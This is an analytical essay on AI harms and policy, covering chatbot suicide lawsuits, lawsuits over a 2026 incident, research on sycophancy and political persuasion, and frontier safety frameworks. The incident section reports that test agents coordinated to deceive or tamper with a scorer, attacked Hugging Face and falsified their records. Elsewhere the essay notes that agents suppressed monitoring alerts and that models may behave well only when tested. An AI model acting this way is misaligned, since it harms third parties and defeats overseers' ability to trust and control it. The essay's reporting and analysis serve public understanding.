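In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had killed himself after months of conversation with one of the invented characters that Character.AI's customers chat with. Garcia's two law firms describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, in a memorandum that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Character.AI argued that a chatbot's words are protected speech, and in May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

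Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. In its answer to the court, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that Adam had bypassed the chatbot's safeguards, in violation of its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Over months of conversation, ChatGPT could have urged Adam to seek help and also done what his parents allege.

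The Raines' suit is one of eight in the memorandum. In all of them, the plaintiffs object mainly to ChatGPT's design rather than to any single answer. They cite a memory that stores intimate details, human mannerisms that suggest empathy, a tendency to affirm users' feelings, pressure to keep the conversation going, and availability at any hour. They argue that these features made users dependent, and that OpenAI sold the product without reasonable testing or warnings. The plaintiffs' lawyers compare ChatGPT with social media products. One of the two firms, the Social Media Victims Law Center, opened in 2021 to bring cases against social media companies.

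These cases fit the platform-harm framing well, but the victims are not mainly children. Five of the eight cases concern deaths, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the dead as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Rules that protect only minors would not have covered three of them. Nor are the victims always users. In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a user whose paranoid beliefs ChatGPT allegedly encouraged, killed his mother and then himself. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over those deaths and accused OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law".

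The state cases are moving slowly. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, including the Raines', under one judge. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. In August the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, including one from a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son had died, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

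In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual content. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. Even with an average that low, a small number of teenagers could be spending hours a day on it, and the lawsuits are about users like that. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections do not work as intended.

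These plaintiffs have an advantage over people who have sued social media companies because they have a transcript of what the chatbot wrote, to whom and when. Someone who studies a feed has to infer its effect from what a user scrolled past. But a transcript can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot, which is what OpenAI disputes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Its benchmark, ExploitGym, gave each AI agent a target program and a known weakness in it. The agent had to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it had got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

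METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to find out what happened next. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

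On 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages where other agents could find them. About 1,200 agents came to use this improvised message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce valid flags without doing the tasks. But their reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained a flag and disqualify any that had cheated, so they spent the next days looking for a way to deceive the scorer or tamper with it. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. On 11 July this work grew into an attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined.

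METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Early accounts, including The Decoder's in July, had described an attempt to steal the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

Several features of the episode match the argument for treating advanced AI as a distinct risk. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and they joined it anyway. Some risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the other agents. They also researched how to alter the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all minor.

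However, the agents were trying to score well on a test. METR doesn't describe them as seeking power or trying to survive, and the episode caused nothing close to a catastrophe.

OpenAI's engineers could switch the agents off, but they first had to know there was a reason to. A group of nonprofits has since alleged in court that the company took days to discover the break-in. Activity on the board fell sharply after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended then.

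METR's account has limits, most of which METR acknowledges. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the account, though METR reports that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. Because there was so much material, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did not examine a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

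### Old laws for a new kind of event

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking civil penalties (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*). He relies on two grounds that legislators wrote without AI in mind.

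One is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean water or a passable road. American governments have used the doctrine against makers of lead paint and opioids. Bonta argues that OpenAI created a nuisance by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, putting infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The California Attorney General's Office said in the announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

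The other ground is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived people with its safety promises while developing models that cheat on tasks, deceive their monitors and attack third parties. He also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said that since July it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions.

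Other plaintiffs have turned to consumer law. Four days before Bonta, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same statute, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Eight states had filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in October under their own consumer protection laws, mainly over dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide, and the collection of children's data. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out how much the states borrowed from their cases against Meta, which had agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over harm to children. The states' suits also cover agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Associated Press' *States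 sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes a sentence in which Idaho's lawyers list lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

On 1 June, before the break-in, Florida pleaded public nuisance against OpenAI in a suit about ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026). Plaintiffs are therefore using the same two bodies of law for a chatbot's effect on its users and for agents that escaped from a test.

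Nuisance law suits the break-in surprisingly well. It does not require an injured customer, so it can apply to a model that a company is still testing. A judge who finds a nuisance can also order a company to change what it does without waiting for a worse incident.

The deception claim fits less well, because it depends on what OpenAI told the public. A developer that ran the same tests but promised nothing would be harder to sue. Under either claim, a judge would have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard for an AI agent, with little precedent. Bonta filed his suit four months after the attack. That delay is tolerable when the victim is a company that survived and could explain what happened, but it would not be for the kind of event that SB 53, California's catastrophic-risk law, is meant to prevent.

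### Help with biological weapons

The chatbot deaths and the break-in provide little evidence about misuse, such as a beginner using a model to make a pathogen. Hong and colleagues tested part of this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They compared novices working with and without help from AI models, 153 in total, in a real laboratory. The help made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

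This is better evidence than a written test, because people can know how to do laboratory work without being able to do it. It counts against the claim that models had made such work easy for beginners by mid-2025. But a trial with 153 people can detect a large effect and may miss a modest one, so "no significant difference" does not mean the difference was zero. The trial also does not show how much a model helps someone with laboratory training, who would be more dangerous to begin with.

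The models have improved since then, and at least one developer has become more cautious. Anthropic sets two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for existing weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

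When a company decides that a model has reached a threshold, it is judging what the model could do, and it can decide this even if nobody has been hurt. The trial measured what people actually did, but with models that are now out of date. Repeating the trial with current models would be far more informative than either the company's judgement or the original trial.

### Why incident counts cannot settle the dispute

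It is tempting to settle the argument by counting. Chatbots have figured in several deaths and AI has caused no catastrophe, so lawmakers should concentrate on chatbots. For rare events, though, a clean record is weak evidence. If the chance of a catastrophe in any year is p, and one year's luck does not affect the next, then the chance of n years without one is

(1 − p)^n.

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore only weak evidence that there is no risk. Someone who starts out thinking that a yearly risk of 1% and a risk of zero are equally likely should, after those ten years, still give the 1% figure a probability of 0.90 / (0.90 + 1), or about 47%. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of risk.

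| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of ten clean years | Belief in that risk after ten clean years, starting from 50% | Clean years needed before such a run would be less than 5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 47% | about 300 |
| 10% | 35% | 26% | 29 |

A record without a catastrophe counts against the highest risk estimates, as the last row shows. Anyone who said in 2016 that AI carried a 10% risk of catastrophe every year should be less confident now. But few people who worry about catastrophe said that. Most of them expect the risk to rise as systems become more capable, in which case the safe years with weaker systems are weak evidence about the years ahead. The record also could never include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

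This arithmetic shows that the absence of a catastrophe cannot settle the question, but not that the risk is 1%. Sceptics find it irritating because someone could use it to defend a false claim in the same way. The case for taking the risk seriously therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as what agents do in tests.

Counting smaller incidents seems more promising because there are more of them, but it is hard to decide what to count. The break-in at Hugging Face could be one incident, or 700 if each agent that took part counts separately. Bonta called it one of 80 known incidents involving loss of control, but Bot Mutiny notes that the Guardian, which reported the figure, did not explain what the 80 were. The four nonprofits allege that companies were investigating dozens of such events, then hundreds, then thousands. Their examples include unauthorised access to an Australian government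 healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts, which most people would consider less serious than the database access.

A count may also rise only because companies have started looking for incidents. METR has asked them to log incidents systematically, to investigate what motivated the agents in the worst ones, and to let outsiders do or check that work. This would make counts from different companies easier to compare. It still would not show how likely a minor incident is to turn into a disaster, because nobody has yet seen that happen.

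Slow harms, by contrast, may be happening all the time without anyone attributing them to AI. According to the plaintiffs' memorandum, OpenAI reported 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect and its users were like everyone else, roughly 9,500 of them would still die by suicide each year, and some would have talked to it beforehand. A list of users who died therefore doesn't measure the chatbot's effect. But if ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, about 95 more of them would die each year, too few to stand out from the ordinary variation in national figures. Unless a family found the conversations, nobody would connect those deaths with AI. If the chatbot instead prevented 95 deaths a year, that would be just as hard to detect.

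## Is manipulation a platform harm or a catastrophic risk?

Manipulation is harder to assign to one framing than most of the harms described so far, because it appears in both. Families suing OpenAI object to features they say made users dependent on ChatGPT, while researchers worried about loss of control expect advanced systems to mislead the people in charge of them.

Manipulation covers at least three things. A company can design a chatbot to keep people coming back, for example by flattering them. A government, a campaign or the chatbot's owner can use it to change many people's political views. And an AI system can deceive the people who oversee it, such as engineers checking whether it is safe to release. Bengio and colleagues treat these as separate problems, with influence and manipulation under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on human autonomy under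 systemic risks.

Some of this isn't manipulation in the strict sense. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. Manipulation is the kind that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. By that definition, a chatbot that changes a voter's mind with accurate facts persuades her without manipulating her, even if its owner has a political motive.

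### Flattery

Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users *sycophancy*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, all of them cases where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, which is a lot of disagreement even if the forum's voters are harsher than most people's friends.

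The researchers then ran an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Some got a flattering version and others a version adjusted not to flatter. After eight rounds of conversation, people in the flattering group rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on people's judgement were larger in a similar experiment with 804 people and imaginary conflicts.

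People stated these intentions after one conversation, and nobody checked who later apologised. But the experiment shows why a company might not fix the problem by itself, because the feature that worsened people's judgement also made them like the product more.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had started to reward the model for "thumbs-up" clicks from users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the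 small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it.

OpenAI was also relying on those customers' reactions to decide whether the model was fit to release. Users react well to flattery, so it misled the company about its own product. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to mislead the company. Even so, a flaw that looks like a typical platform harm had weakened human oversight, which people worried about loss of control want to protect.

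### Changing people's political views

Chatbots can be very persuasive in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked people how far they agreed with statements on British politics before and after a conversation with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message it had written, and for the newer GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

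A chatbot can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that a persuasive conversation with a chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than people who had chatted about something neutral. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not reliably win the most signatures. A developer that measures only opinions could therefore miss an effect on behaviour.

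Manipulative tactics do not seem to make an AI model much more persuasive. Akbulut and other researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, gave 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India a choice about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third read information cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one option. For half of these people, the instructions also told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, the model used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not. Yet the two versions did about equally well at changing people's views on policy, and both did better than the cards.

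The results differed by subject. On investments, telling the model to manipulate people did more to strengthen the beliefs they already held. On health, the model without that instruction strengthened existing beliefs less than the cards did. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not reliably predict how many people it will sway, and that developers need to test both.

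In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that the conversation took place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a platform similar to ChatGPT, gave registered voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

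Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's views vary), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote among the participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

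Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it relates to everyday questions about money and work, and after five weeks they added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention of it. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on the people reached was roughly

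0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

If those people had changed their views as much as the ones who had the open conversation, the average for the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The hidden persuasion was therefore also weak on the people it reached. In conversations where it raised basic income, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

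People who used the altered chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed users harder would probably influence each of them more, but it would also be easier to catch.

This is the best evidence so far against the fear that a company could quietly sway an electorate by changing a chatbot's instructions. It supports the view that both camps exaggerate, at least on this subject. It does not rule out larger effects from a model trained specifically to persuade, or from a chatbot that someone has confided in for years. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election. They also cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, a small share of a very large number.

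Political persuasion fits neither framing well. A manipulated election could be a disaster for a democracy without killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property, so it could fall outside a law like California's SB 53. It also has no victim like those in the chatbot lawsuits. No voter could sue over the effect measured in the experiment, where hidden persuasion moved the average person by 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

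### Deceiving the people in charge

An AI system that deceives its overseers needs to mislead very few people and may not have to persuade them of anything. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to fool an automatic scorer and did not persuade an engineer to help them. A model's score on a test of political persuasion is therefore probably a poor measure of this danger, although a persuasive model might also be better at convincing an employee to give it access.

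Both OpenAI and Google keep the two apart. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts deception by a model under loss of control. The middle of its three tiers describes a model that can reliably avoid detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a separate "stealth and situational awareness" level for models that can get around basic oversight and find out relevant details of the setting they run in. A model reaches this level when Google can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

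Training that rewards models for human approval can produce both flattery, such as a chatbot telling a user that his quarrel was someone else's fault, and false assurances, such as a model saying to a tester that its faulty program works.

### How the developers classify it

OpenAI and Google have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. The first, trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling severe risks, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and models that act autonomously. On 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the flattering update, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

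OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would now track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". It would address persuasion through other measures, such as rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It was probably the last, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back.

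Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly to OpenAI dropping persuasion from the framework. He thought including it had been one of the best things about the first version, and noted that OpenAI had not even kept it on its list of subjects for further research.

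Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, said the addition put into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. The new threshold applies to a model that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably be expected. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps the threshold but calls it exploratory. Google advises against costly security measures to stop people stealing such a model, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society has other defences.

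The two companies may therefore disagree less than their frameworks suggest. Both regard manipulation as a slower danger, but Google responded with lighter precautions, while OpenAI removed the category from its framework.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a limited form. In 2026 it published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, whose Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers harmful manipulation. The framework lists manipulation beside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but sets tiers of increasing risk only for the other three. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework, which still leaves persuasion out, "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious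 risks.

When OpenAI tracks a category of risk, as it does with cyberattacks, test results can trigger safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities. That level requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI has no such level for persuasion, so no persuasion test result could trigger the same response.

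However, a threshold guarantees less than it may seem to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Companies often used words such as "severe" without defining them in a way outsiders could check. Google's manipulation threshold has this problem because it depends on what counts as a "substantial" change in beliefs and "severe" harm.

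### What turns on the label

Lawmakers who see manipulation as a platform harm will tend to regulate product design, require companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, and let users sue. Those who see it as a catastrophic risk will want developers to test models before release and hold back any that cross a threshold. The evidence doesn't support using only one of these approaches.

Flattery harms particular users, who may have transcripts to show a court, so lawsuits are a reasonable remedy. Developers can also test for it before release, much as Cheng and colleagues tested models already on the market. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, as it already did over other safety risks. This applies a method from the catastrophic-risk side to a harm that the platform-harm side cares about.

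Tests before release can overstate or understate the risk of political persuasion. They measure the effect of a persuasive conversation once it has begun, which greatly overstates the effect of hidden persuasion in ordinary use. They also cannot detect instructions that a company adds after release. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Google's threshold covers misuse by "threat actors", which does not obviously include the company that runs the chatbot. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly give chatbots the same prompts and check whether the answers have become more political. This should work well for crude changes like Grok's, but less well if a chatbot adapts its arguments to what it remembers about each user, because an auditor's new account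 would have no such history.

Disclosure seems to protect people less than lawmakers might hope. People in the open conversation about basic income could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and rated it as far more biased than a chatbot that had talked about autumn. The open conversation still shifted their views much more than the hidden persuasion did. Other research that Velez and colleagues cite found that a chatbot influences people less when they see it as biased or have had a short lesson about AI. A notice that tells people only that they are talking to a machine doesn't tell them that it is biased or how to resist its influence.

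None of the platform-harm remedies does much about a model that deceives its developer. Testing is necessary, but Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a model could behave well only during tests. Developers therefore also have to monitor the model after testing.

### Should emotional harm be a category of its own?

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, think that both framings miss something, and propose a new class of safety risks that exist only because people have emotions. It would cover chatbots, social media feeds, and software that guesses how people feel from their faces or voices. They distinguish these risks from excessive use. Someone might talk to an AI companion for only twenty minutes a day and still lose patience with human friends, who disagree and have needs of their own.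 Other people can suffer too, such as a partner who never gets an apology because a chatbot said none was needed.

They find that existing laws cover little of this. China's rules on human-like AI services, which also require providers to prevent overdependence, are the only ones they found that explicitly prohibit several such practices. The EU's AI Act mentions emotions only in relation to systems that recognise them, and the relevant laws in California and New York apply to companion chatbots. A general-purpose chatbot or a video feed can affect people's emotions without falling under any of these provisions.

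One objection is that this makes "safety" too broad. Ifländer and colleagues' definition covers any effect on a person's emotional life, however small, that sets back their psychological wellbeing, "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". It could cover a chatbot that correctly tells a man he was wrong in a quarrel, since that might make him miserable for a week, although Cheng's experiments suggest that a good chatbot should tell him. A regulator who applied the definition literally could also overrule an adult's own account of how he feels. Those who already want separate names for separate risks, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, would have another reason to object.

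Measurement is also a problem. Ifländer and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't yet have the measures of wellbeing they would need in training. Their finding that chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages comes from conversations with users who had already suffered some harm, so it can't be used to estimate how common sycophancy is among other users.

The objection is a good reason to keep their definition out of law, but it doesn't justify ignoring what they describe. OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and said it would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. Researchers could measure slow emotional effects without first agreeing on a name for them. Velez and colleagues followed thousands of people for three months while they used a chatbot for their own purposes. Someone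 could repeat the study, replacing the chatbot that argues about basic income with one that flatters less than usual, and then ask the participants' friends and partners whether anything had changed.

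## Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms, and do they serve the industry?

Critics of the catastrophic-risk framing often say it hurts the victims of present-day AI by drawing attention away from them. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and then replies to it.

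Critics of catastrophe warnings make three claims: that the warnings make the public stop caring about present harms, that they draw researchers and funders away from those harms, and that AI companies promote distant dangers to avoid rules on the products they sell now. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### Do people stop caring about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from present harms. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in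 the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how much seeing the headlines about existential threats changed the average rating, compared with seeing no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

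| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 in the US) | May 2024 (1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK) | June 2024 (4,800 in the US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

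The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. If they also distracted people from present harms, the last three rows should be negative, and only one figure is. The drop of 0.42 in the May experiment narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), so it deserves some attention. But the June experiment was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one per category, and it did not find the drop again. Its estimate of +0.11 has an uncorrected p-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% interval of roughly

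0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or −0.2 to +0.4.

A drop of 0.42 is therefore unlikely among Americans, though a much smaller one is possible. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but it has two limits. People answered straight after reading the headlines, and years of alarming news might affect them differently. They also rated each risk separately, so they could give extinction a high score without lowering their score for bias, whereas a newspaper editor with one front page or a voter with time to write one letter has to choose between them.

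### Which warnings move people to act

Two message tests come closer to forcing a choice. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times.

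Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last among most groups of respondents, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Mental health also did badly, but mainly because of one message, in which a user complained that an AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Without that message, people picked the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one can make the whole theme look unpopular.

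In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, reported a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different AI harms, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The trial also measured some behaviour. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

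Neither team is neutral. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to press for AI regulation, and they address part of their paper to fellow members of the "AI safety community". Social Change Lab's director sought money for message experiments on Manifund by promising findings that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. The group's other funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder worked with Extinction Rebellion, so a reader might doubt the result that environmental harm came first. Random assignment and a plan registered in advance make it harder for such sympathies to affect the result. The two teams' interests make their finding on extinction more believable, since people who want to prevent a catastrophe would presumably have liked to learn that warning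 about it works.

The results suggest that extinction is a poor distraction, because most people don't find it very compelling. They are weaker evidence about other catastrophes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well in the American test, and best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports another Social Change Lab finding, that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. California's SB 53, which covers bioweapons and attacks on banks, is closer to these subjects than to extinction.

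Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, in the hope that a mobilised public will then support measures against severe risks too. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots spread in August 2025. Under this plan, people worried about catastrophe would be using the victims of present harms to get attention for their own cause, which reverses the usual complaint that they distract from those harms. Bereaved parents may welcome the help or resent it. The plan also might not work, because a legislature can respond to public anger about chatbots by regulating only chatbots. In the American focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely saw the problem as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

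The two camps sometimes campaign together. In February 2026 PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most capable systems, organised a march in London with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Speakers talked about extinction, corporate power and autonomous weapons, while many marchers worried about data centres or AI companies using artists' work. About 300 people attended at the peak, making it the largest AI protest Britain had seen, though tiny by London's standards.

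### Where researchers put their effort

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers by their titles and abstracts. The papers came from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and in 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

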